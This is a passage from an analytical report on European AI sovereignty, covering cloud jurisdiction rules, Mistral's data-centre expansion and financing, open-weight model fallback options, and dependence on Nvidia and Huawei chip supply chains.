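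A local operator can make hosted models harder to cut off or inspect. Suppose a German company runs the data centre, employs all the administrators and licenses its software from an American supplier. If the supplier has no access to customer data, it has none to produce under the CLOUD Act. This protection is much weaker if the supplier owns the operator or if the supplier's engineers can log in to fix problems. The supplier could still stop sending updates, although the installed software would probably keep running for a while.

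France tests for these distinctions through SecNumCloud, a qualification that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services suitable for sensitive data. One of its stated aims is to protect data from foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% of it individually or 39% collectively. The technology can be American, though. S3NS, a Thales subsidiary that runs Google's cloud software in France, obtained the qualification in December 2025. A French hospital that uses S3NS gets much stronger protection from American disclosure orders than it would from a promise to keep its data in Paris, but it still relies on Google to maintain the software.

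### Europe's rules for sovereign clouds

The European Commission uses its own purchasing to apply similar ideas. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework assesses providers against eight objectives:

1. Strategic control
2. Law and jurisdiction
3. Data and AI
4. Operations
5. Supply chain
6. Technology
7. Security and compliance
8. Environmental sustainability

Bidders must reach minimum assurance levels, known as SEAL levels. They also receive a sovereignty score, which counts towards the quality of the bid, as Stark and Wilkie explain. The minimums probably matter more, because with a score alone, a provider could make up for exposure to foreign law by doing well on energy use. But the framework applies to what the Commission buys, so a private bank can ignore it.

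The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic. The act is meant to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers, and it includes four assurance levels for cloud services and rules for public purchasing. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still lists it as legislation in progress.

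Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (Tech Times, 2026) asserts that no American provider could legally meet the proposal's standards because of the CLOUD Act. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), the industry association CCIA calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the market. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo. They argue that it treats dependence as an information security problem, and they object to a legal threshold based on "the preservation of public order".

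Tech Times' claim is too broad. The four levels presumably have different requirements, and the French example shows that American technology can pass a strict test when a local company operates it. The upper levels could still exclude services that American companies run themselves. The effect on the market would depend on how many public contracts had to use those levels, and Warso and Irion's criticism matters most on that point.

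Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States, an ally for decades, could deny it civilian GPS signals in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI and think assurances of access would be even less credible, because private companies own the models. The parallel is imperfect because a frontier model falls behind in months, whereas Galileo's satellites do the same job for years.

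### What a local copy protects

The Munich hospital runs an open-weight model on its own accelerators, and the Madrid bank uses the same model through an American host. The June order would have affected them quite differently from a company that relied on Fable.

| Event | Munich hospital | Madrid bank | Customer of a closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws or changes the model | Keeps its version | Keeps its version if the host still offers it | Loses it or gets the new version |
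| The US orders American companies to stop serving foreigners | Copy keeps running | Must find another host | Must find another model |
| A US court orders disclosure of stored prompts | No American host has them | Host may have to comply | Developer or cloud provider may have to comply |
| A court in the customer's own country orders disclosure | Must comply | Must comply | Must comply |

The hospital's protection depends on the rest of its system being local too. Many organisations send error logs to a monitoring service, check employees' passwords through an outside company or let a supplier's engineers connect remotely. Stark and Wilkie point out that each can carry information abroad or give an outsider control. If the hospital's staff log in through an American identity service, an order against that service could lock them out of a model still running in the basement.

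The bank could download the weights now as insurance, since storing 1.56 TB on a disk costs very little. It would also have to arrange a European host or enough accelerators of its own before an emergency, because many other customers would be looking for the same capacity during one. It should run some of its real work on the spare system every few months to discover any drop in accuracy before a shutdown.

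If no successor appeared, a saved copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the best public closed models by December 2027, by Raschka's measure. That gap may hardly matter for summarising patient letters, but a security team facing attackers with newer models would still need either continued access to someone else's hosted frontier model or a developer that keeps publishing new weights.

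## Renting, building or sharing compute: the developer's options

A developer that wants to keep publishing weights needs compute for every new model and the experiments that come before it. It can rent accelerators from a foreign or domestic cloud provider, build its own data centres, or apply for time on a public supercomputer. It can also skip most of the work by continuing to train a model someone else has published. To compare these arrangements, it can ask who could stop its work, how quickly they could do so, and how much money and time it would need to replace the lost compute.

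Suppose the Lyon company needs 2,000 of the newest accelerators all year, or far fewer if it starts from someone else's weights.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | How quickly | What a replacement would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud provider | The provider or its government | Hours to weeks | $70 million a year, if another provider has 2,000 accelerators free |
| Domestic cloud provider | The provider or the company's own government | Hours to weeks | The same rent, with fewer providers to choose from |
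| Own data centre | Lenders, a landlord or the company's own government | Usually months | About $215 million and most of a year, or renting in the meantime |
| Public supercomputer | The public body that allocates time | Usually when the allocation ends | A new application, or renting |
| Continued training from open weights | Whoever supplies the smaller cluster | Hours to weeks | Under $1 million for a final run, if a suitable base model exists |

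The rent estimate assumes $4 an hour per accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At about 2.4 kilowatts each, the apparent average at Mistral's main site, 2,000 accelerators need 4.9 megawatts. Building therefore costs about as much as three years of rent, before electricity and staff. A developer that isn't sure it will still need the machines in three years should probably rent.

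### Renting abroad or at home

When a developer loses a rented cluster, the delay usually hurts it more than the extra cost. If the Lyon company's provider ended the contract halfway through a 90-day training run, and a replacement charged $6 an hour instead of $4, the second half would cost an extra $4.3 million. If the company needed three months to find 2,000 free accelerators, its model would come out three months late, which is about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged behind the closed models in early December.

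Leading American laboratories also rent compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis where SpaceXAI owns the chips but Anthropic and Cursor also use them. SpaceXAI makes competing models, so Anthropic depends on a rival for some of its compute. But both companies are subject to the same government, unlike the Lyon company and its American provider.

Renting from a French provider would remove most of that foreign exposure, but finding one big enough is harder. In a post written before the French company Scaleway had Blackwell chips, NVIDIA said Scaleway's capacity of just over a thousand GPUs was the largest of any European cloud. The Lyon company needs about twice that. Scaleway has since added newer B300s, and Mistral now rents out compute as well. Still, there are so few large domestic providers that a customer that lost one might have to go back to an American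 provider.

### Mistral's move away from renting

In February 2024 Mistral signed a multi-year partnership that gave it access to Microsoft's Azure infrastructure for developing and running its models. EU regulators took an interest in the deal, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. Microsoft also invested €15 million, very little compared with Mistral's current valuation of about €21 billion. Microsoft's stake has probably shrunk, because it did not take part in Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026, as Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

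Until 2026, Mistral relied on Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave to run its models and supply customers with GPUs, according to The Next Web (2026). Using three providers protected it against any one ending its contract. But all three are American, so a single order from the US government could have affected them all.

Mistral announced its own cloud, Mistral Compute, on 11 June 2025. VentureBeat reported that it would start with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in Essonne, south of Paris. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) presented it as an alternative for customers who did not want to depend on American or Chinese clouds. Customers could rent bare servers or a fully managed service. Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* dates procurement to April 2025 and the arrival of the first chips to July. The chips served production traffic from February 2026 and were available to outside customers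 in March.

Mistral went from procurement to production in only ten months, helped by not having to construct a building. The site at Bruyères-le-Châtel belongs to Eclairion, a French company that houses other firms' servers in modular units and can supply up to 60 MW there, according to Data Center Dynamics' *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*. Mistral also appears to use another company's site for its second French data centre. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a 10 MW data centre for inference at Les Ulis, also south of Paris. This appears to be the 10 MW cluster that the American company Digital Realty agreed to host on its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*).

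A landlord controls the power, cooling and physical access to the servers but doesn't need access to the data on them. Eclairion could in principle shut Mistral out in a dispute, and a French court would decide whether it was entitled to. The second site has an American landlord, which creates some foreign exposure, but only for about a fifth of Mistral's French capacity.

If Mistral lost Bruyères-le-Châtel, renting 18,000 replacement accelerators at $4 an hour would cost about $630 million a year, compared with the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue it hopes to reach by the end of 2026. It would probably have to rent most of them from the American providers it was trying to leave.

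### Borrowing against accelerators

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The lenders were seven banks, most of them French, including the state investment bank Bpifrance. Linklaters, the law firm that advised them, calls the loan Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPU infrastructure. If Mistral failed to repay a loan of this kind, the banks could claim the equipment and its earnings, but would have only a limited claim on Mistral's other assets. This protects the rest of the company, but the banks could end up with the GPUs.

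The loan's terms are not public, as Laurent noted in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026). If Mistral repaid it in equal instalments over five years at 8% interest, it would pay about $208 million a year, or $1.72 an hour for each GPU. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the cost would double to $3.44 per hour of use. Electricity, rent and staff would add to this, so at a market price of $4 an hour Mistral would earn very little and might lose money.

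Lenders therefore want to know who will use the accelerators before they finance them. In *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026), Stanciuc describes a similar loan of about $1 billion, which the American cloud company Lambda took out to buy chips that Microsoft would lease. Because Microsoft is so rich, the lenders take little risk that the chips will sit idle.

In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure, according to Dastin in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft will use part of the new capacity, which includes thousands of Nvidia's latest Vera Rubin GPUs, for its own cloud and AI services (Microsoft, 2026). Mistral, which once rented compute from Microsoft, will now be its supplier. As a customer, Microsoft can't switch off Mistral's machines, but Mistral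 could struggle to repay its loans if Microsoft left.

### European Compute Units

Most companies are too small to do what Microsoft did. On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced a plan to combine demand from several of them. Each customer commits to spending over multiple years and receives European Compute Units (ECUs), which it can use for any of Mistral's compute products once the capacity exists. Mistral AI says in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that the combined long-term demand will help determine what gets built and where.

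Mistral's ECUs are a forward sale of compute, as Stanciuc explains in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026). Customers commit for around five years and can't leave early. Mistral can show those commitments to a bank as evidence of future income and borrow money to build the capacity. Customers get a claim on scarce compute but bear some of the risk that it arrives late.

The first five customers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. ASML is also a major investor in Mistral and led its €1.7 billion funding round in 2025. Stanciuc points out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand on the open market than an order from a stranger. The same applies to Caisse des Dépôts, because the French state wants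 Mistral to succeed. This may not matter to a bank, which mainly needs the customers to be able to pay, as these probably are.

Mistral would need enormous customer commitments to pay for its plan of up to 1 gigawatt (GW) by 2030. Suppose banks lent 70 cents for every dollar that customers had committed. Borrowing the $44 billion that a gigawatt typically costs would then take $63 billion in commitments, or about $12.6 billion a year for five years. Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is less than a tenth of that yearly amount. It can raise some of the money from shareholders and build in stages, using income from the first sites to help fund the next, but it would still need commitments from more customers than the five it has so far.

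Borrowing may also become more expensive. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that in October lenders were wary of a $5 billion debt deal for a Norwegian data-centre project backed by Anthropic, and that the deal carried high interest rates. Mistral is far smaller than Anthropic, so it is unlikely to get better terms without strong guarantees.

### What is running and what is only planned

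Mistral's plans are easy to confuse with its capacity.

| Project | Power | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Running |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Due to be fully running by September 2026 |
| Sweden | About 27 MW (estimate) | Under construction |
| All Mistral's European sites | 200 MW | Goal for the end of 2027 |
| All Mistral's European sites | Up to 1 GW | Goal for 2030 |
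| Campus AI at Fouju, a joint venture | 240 MW, then 700 MW | Grid power due by the end of 2027 and before the end of 2029 |
| Campus AI across France | Up to 3 GW | Goal |

*Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reported in September that Mistral had one facility running near Paris and one under construction in Sweden. The capacity estimate for the Swedish site is its expected cost of $1.2 billion, reported in Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*, divided by Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt. The three sites together total about 81 MW. To reach its 2027 goal of 200 MW, Mistral would have to add about 119 MW in little over a year, by expanding these sites or adding others.

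The number of accelerators at Bruyères-le-Châtel is not certain. In June NVIDIA described 18,000 GB200s as operational, and the March loan was for 13,800 GB300s. If these were separate purchases, Mistral would have 31,800 GPUs sharing 44 MW, or less than 1.4 kilowatts each. A GB300 can use about that much, which would leave no power for the rest of the server. The 13,800 are therefore probably part of the 18,000, which gives a more realistic 2.4 kilowatts each.

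Mistral co-owns a separate project, Campus AI, with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, but doesn't control it. The first site, at Fouju near Paris, has a planned capacity of 1.4 GW, and the owners raised their goal for the whole country to 3 GW in June, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). RTE (2026), the French grid operator, signed an accelerated connection contract for Fouju in January, which still allows almost two years for the first 240 MW. That contract is much firmer than the 3 GW goal, but the project still needs money for buildings and accelerators.

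Some projects also fall through. Fluidstack, which was to help install Mistral's first cluster, had separately planned a $10 billion site in northern France. Laurent cites a March Bloomberg report that Fluidstack had decided to concentrate on the United States instead.

Mealha quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that the compute Mistral owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". He probably meant that the share of its compute that Mistral owns would rise to around 100%, because he had just said that Mistral planned to rely fully on capacity it was building itself. Growth of 100% would only double Mistral's capacity, which contradicts its goal for 2027.

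### Mistral's sites next to the largest American ones

The largest American sites already have about as much power as Mistral hopes to have in 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of computing power in operation, Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824 MW. New Carlisle has about 24 times the power of Bruyères-le-Châtel.

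Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates $47 billion per gigawatt with Vera Rubin chips, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Mistral's €4 billion (about $4.6 billion) programme for France and Sweden would pay for about 105 MW of complete data centres at Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt. Mistral uses other companies' buildings, so it might spend most of the money on hardware, but even then it would get only about 153 MW. Reaching 200 MW will take more money, presumably from Microsoft, the September funding round or further loans.

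If Les Ulis opened on time, Mistral now has about 54 MW. To reach 1 GW by the end of 2030, it would have to roughly double its capacity every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 each year. So even if Mistral met its goal, it would keep its present distance from the leaders only if they grew at the lower rate, and would fall far behind if they grew at the higher one. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is close to the higher rate.

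Mistral doesn't need a data center as large as New Carlisle to train a strong open-weight model, though. Training one with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 on 50 trillion tokens would take about 22 million H100 GPU-hours. If Mistral's newer GPUs are twice as fast, 18,000 of them could finish in about 25 days. Mistral would still need compute for failed experiments, later rounds of training and serving customers, and its researchers would need to match Moonshot's. But Bruyères-le-Châtel is probably big enough for the final run without any foreign cloud provider.

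### What Mistral still shares with others

Mistral still sells its models through American companies. Customers can get Mistral Medium 3.5 through Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio platforms, and can run Mistral's open models on their own hardware with Microsoft's Azure Local software. An order barring Microsoft from serving foreigners would cut off foreign customers who use the versions Microsoft hosts. Those with a fully disconnected Azure Local system could keep using the models, at least until they needed an update.

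Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud accounts, so their exposure depends on whose cloud they use. A French bank that runs a Mistral model on Amazon's cloud is in the same position as the Madrid bank with its American host, even though the model is French.

Customers who use Mistral's own service can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States. Mistral still allows limited transfers outside the chosen region to sub-processors, which are other companies that handle customer data on its behalf, for example to provide technical support. A careful customer would check what data each sub-processor receives and where.

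Mistral is also looking beyond Europe. In August it announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros with HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to develop Arabic-language models and sell AI to regulated industries. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026), Mistral "will explore" using HUMAIN's data centres for customers in the region, which is not yet a commitment to rent capacity.

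A developer can own its data centres and still need foreign permission to grow, as HUMAIN does. HUMAIN develops its own Arabic models and has plenty of money and energy. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy American chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That is nearly twice the number of GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The US government can't easily switch off chips HUMAIN has already installed, but it can refuse the next licence. If Mistral rented compute from HUMAIN, it would have to work within HUMAIN's terms as well as its own.

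### Public supercomputers

Apertus, the Swiss model whose weights, data and code are public, came out in September 2025. Swiss universities trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate used for K3 puts this at about 4.4 million H100 hours, worth around $9 million at $2 an hour.

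The Swiss authorities could have stopped the work by giving the machine's time to someone else, but a foreign cloud provider could not have. Public supercomputers also serve climate scientists, physicists and others, and their operators usually award time for a particular project. A developer that relied on one would have to apply again for its next model, and would normally need other hardware to serve paying customers.

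Apertus is much weaker than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at reasoning and coding, although by these estimates it took more computation to train (6.3 × 10²⁴ operations against 4.9 × 10²⁴). A shortage of compute for the main training run therefore can't fully explain the gap. Much of it must come from the data, the later rounds of training and the team's experience, which time on a supercomputer doesn't provide.

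France has used public compute for smaller models. The software company LINAGORA and its research partners trained the Luciole models, which have up to 23 billion parameters, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. They also published the training data.

The EU wants to offer far more shared compute. In July 2026 the European Commission opened tenders for up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced processors. Mealha reports that the Commission hopes to attract more than €30 billion of investment and that no site is expected to operate before 2027 or 2028. 100,000 processors like Mistral's would need about 244 MW and cost nearly $11 billion. At that price, €30 billion (about $35 billion) would pay for three sites rather than seven. The Commission could close the gap with more private money, cheaper processors or smaller first phases.

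All seven at full size would have about 1.7 GW between them, less than New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have today, and many users would share it. A developer given a tenth of one gigafactory would have 10,000 processors, a little over half of what Mistral already has, though that would be a big improvement for the Lyon company. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling capacity across a region because few European countries could afford such a site alone. But countries that share a machine have to agree on who uses it, and a developer could lose its place because of a dispute between governments it has no influence over.

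### Continuing from someone else's weights

The cheapest option is to train an existing open-weight model further. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of at most three dozen people produced the model in three months and never used more than 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole programme cost about $40 million, mostly for research and engineering that the company can reuse.

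The team updated all of the model's weights and tried to teach it new skills without making it forget old ones. The average score on the team's tests rose from 73.0 for the original Qwen to 78.5 for the new model, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5. On a test of legal work by AI agents, the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7.

Thomson Reuters chose tests that focus heavily on law, so the average is a better measure of the model's value to lawyers than of its general ability. The model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, far below Kimi K3's 66.8. Chen and colleagues describe forgetting as almost completely eliminated, which seems too generous for coding. The drop might not matter to a law firm, but a company that wants a programming assistant should start with a different model.

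Alibaba can't stop this work, because it can't take back the weights. If Thomson Reuters rented its GPUs from a cloud provider, that provider could stop it, but far more providers can supply 368 accelerators than 18,000. The American cloud company Lambda was one of the project's partners. Repeating the final run elsewhere would cost Thomson Reuters about $740,000 at $4 an hour for each GPU. The same amount of training on Kimi K3 would still cost only a few million dollars. It would take about six times as much computation, because K3 has 104 billion active parameters and Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion.

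Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data Alibaba used and that they still depend on hardware from others. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin and colleagues draw a model's history as a network in which each dataset or set of weights is a point and each round of training is an arrow to the next. Thomson Reuters can repeat the last few rounds, from Qwen's weights to its own model, but not the earlier ones, from Alibaba's data to Qwen's weights, because Alibaba has not published what that would require. Outsiders can trace the whole history of Apertus.

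Lin and colleagues wanted a model that didn't depend on another company's weights, so they trained one from scratch, using public data and only a few GPUs for most of the experiments. The model is competitive with those built on other companies' weights, but it is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance and can't write text such as a legal brief. They expect the first larger systems built this way to be hybrids, in which a closed frontier model might plan a search and hand parts of it to fully open models.

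A developer that builds a general-purpose model from Qwen saves most of the cost of training but has to accept Alibaba's decisions about the base model. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Thomson Reuters could apply its methods to another developer's model, probably within months. If every developer of strong open-weight models stopped, Thomson Reuters would eventually have to train its own base. Training one on the scale of K3 could cost $43 million for the final run alone and would take a much larger team and cluster than Thomson Reuters used.

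## Chips as the dependence that remains

Mistral owns the accelerators at Bruyères-le-Châtel, so no cloud provider can take them away. But it bought them from Nvidia, and it will need many more to reach its goal of 200 MW. In June 2026, Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said of advanced AI chips, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He thought it was too early for Mistral to design its own. The Lyon company and the Munich hospital also depend on chips from outside Europe.

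### How companies make an accelerator

An accelerator combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the numbers. No company does all the work of making one.

| Step | Nvidia's accelerators | Huawei's Ascend accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei (China) |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China), and TSMC for many earlier chips |
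| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT (China), plus stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older imported machines |
| Software | CUDA, from Nvidia | CANN, from Huawei |

Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon with light, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires, because an ordinary circuit board would carry data between them too slowly. Programmers use the finished chip through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a customer that switches to another chipmaker may have to rewrite and retest its code.

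A country that designed its own accelerator would still need a factory to make it. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most advanced AI chips. US export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, which is how the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020. Europe controls one important step, lithography, through ASML. This gives it bargaining power, but it still needs finished chips to run models.

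### Power over the next purchase and over installed chips

If the US government banned sales of accelerators to France, Mistral's 18,000 GPUs would keep running, since they don't need authorization from Nvidia to operate. Mistral would lose repairs and replacements, and eventually software updates. If 5% of the GPUs broke each year, it would still have about 15,400 after three years.

If Mistral couldn't buy more chips, it would fall behind its competitors much faster than it lost the chips it had. If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 35 times as large after three years. A seller's power to refuse the next purchase therefore takes effect slowly, but a developer that wants to stay near the frontier can't ignore it for long.

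A foreign government would have much more power if it could locate installed chips or switch them off remotely. No US law in force requires chips to allow either. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill in early December 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to any foreign country. The requirement could therefore cover Mistral's future purchases, even though the bill's main target is smuggling to China. The quoted passage requires a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but not a way to disable it.

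The department could choose between inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and "ping" location checks, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in mainland China. Inspections are easier to evade if the owner knows when they are coming, and Rehman sensibly objects that the bill specifies only "periodic" ones.

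The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

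The bill could become law soon. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Commerce Department can also set conditions for individual buyers, as it did with the security and reporting requirements it attached to HUMAIN's purchase.

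### Counting foreign partners in national AI projects

Many governments now pay for AI projects of their own to reduce their dependence on other countries. CNAS tracks these projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out the method. A project qualifies only if it has all of the following:

- A formal government commitment, with money or other resources behind it.
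- An explicit national purpose, such as security, economic strength or protecting a language.
- A substantial investment in infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data.

If a project critically depends on an organisation's technology, CNAS lists that organisation, including the chipmaker, as a partner even when there is no formal partnership.

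The April version of the index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by one of the index's authors. About 70% had a foreign partner. That share had fallen to 63% by the August update, which covers 184 projects, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

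CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. The government does still depend on American chips, but it is less exposed to a sudden loss of service. An American cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a national data centre keeps working if the chipmaker stops selling to its owner.

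The fall from 70% to 63% probably overstates how much independence governments have gained, because the remaining projects have no *disclosed* foreign partner but may still depend on foreign chips. The entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, names only Korean partners, yet SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. The entry for a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify the accelerators, which will almost certainly come from abroad.

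The percentages also give every project equal weight, so a $4.2 million computing grant in Cape Town counts as much as a $3.5 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi. The percentages measure how common foreign partners are, but not how much of the world's national AI spending depends on them.

### Huawei's separate supply

CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. China has come closest to building a separate supply, but Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies. It added that SMIC and CXMT still imported chemicals and materials available from only one source.

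SMIC is taking over more of the production of logic dies. US export controls restrict its access to advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Memory is an even tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with memory from these sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
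|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 510,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |

Epoch AI compares chips by converting their rated performance into a number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia because it makes a quarter as many chips and its average chip has about a seventh of the performance. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

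Huawei compensates partly by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 GPUs. This works best where electricity is plentiful, as it is in China.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They estimated each building's power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, and identified which buildings were running from moving fans and water vapour. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

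The 90% confidence interval for that estimate is 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. Horinger uses about 170 MW, or 18% of Colossus 2's power, so it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt.

Horinger is still big enough to train a strong model. Its chips are equivalent to nearly twice the 18,000 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. A final run on the scale of K3, generously estimated at 22 million H100-hours, would take Horinger about 11 days on paper, or about 23 days if its chips ran half as efficiently. A developer would need far more compute for experiments and serving customers, but the gap with Colossus 2 doesn't by itself rule out another open-weight model like K3.

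### Why serving on Ascend is easier than training

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The company said the system already handled large-scale user traffic, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and a single answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

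DeepSeek also reported that each chip could process 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2% of them were already in memory from earlier requests, so the chip computed only about 26,000 a second from scratch. These figures don't show how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that the same software supports Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia's chips could still be handling most of the traffic.

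Serving a model suits Ascend chips partly because the work can be split among many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. In training, thousands of chips update the same weights and have to exchange results at every step, so they all wait for the slowest. Failures are also more disruptive in training. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a group of 128 chips serving one copy would have a failure about every two weeks, and its users could move to another copy. A training cluster of 20,000 chips would have a failure about every two hours, and each could force the developer to go back to the last saved state.

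Training also takes more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the latest corrections and running averages of earlier corrections. For K3, that would be about 45 TB, or 29 times the size of the download.

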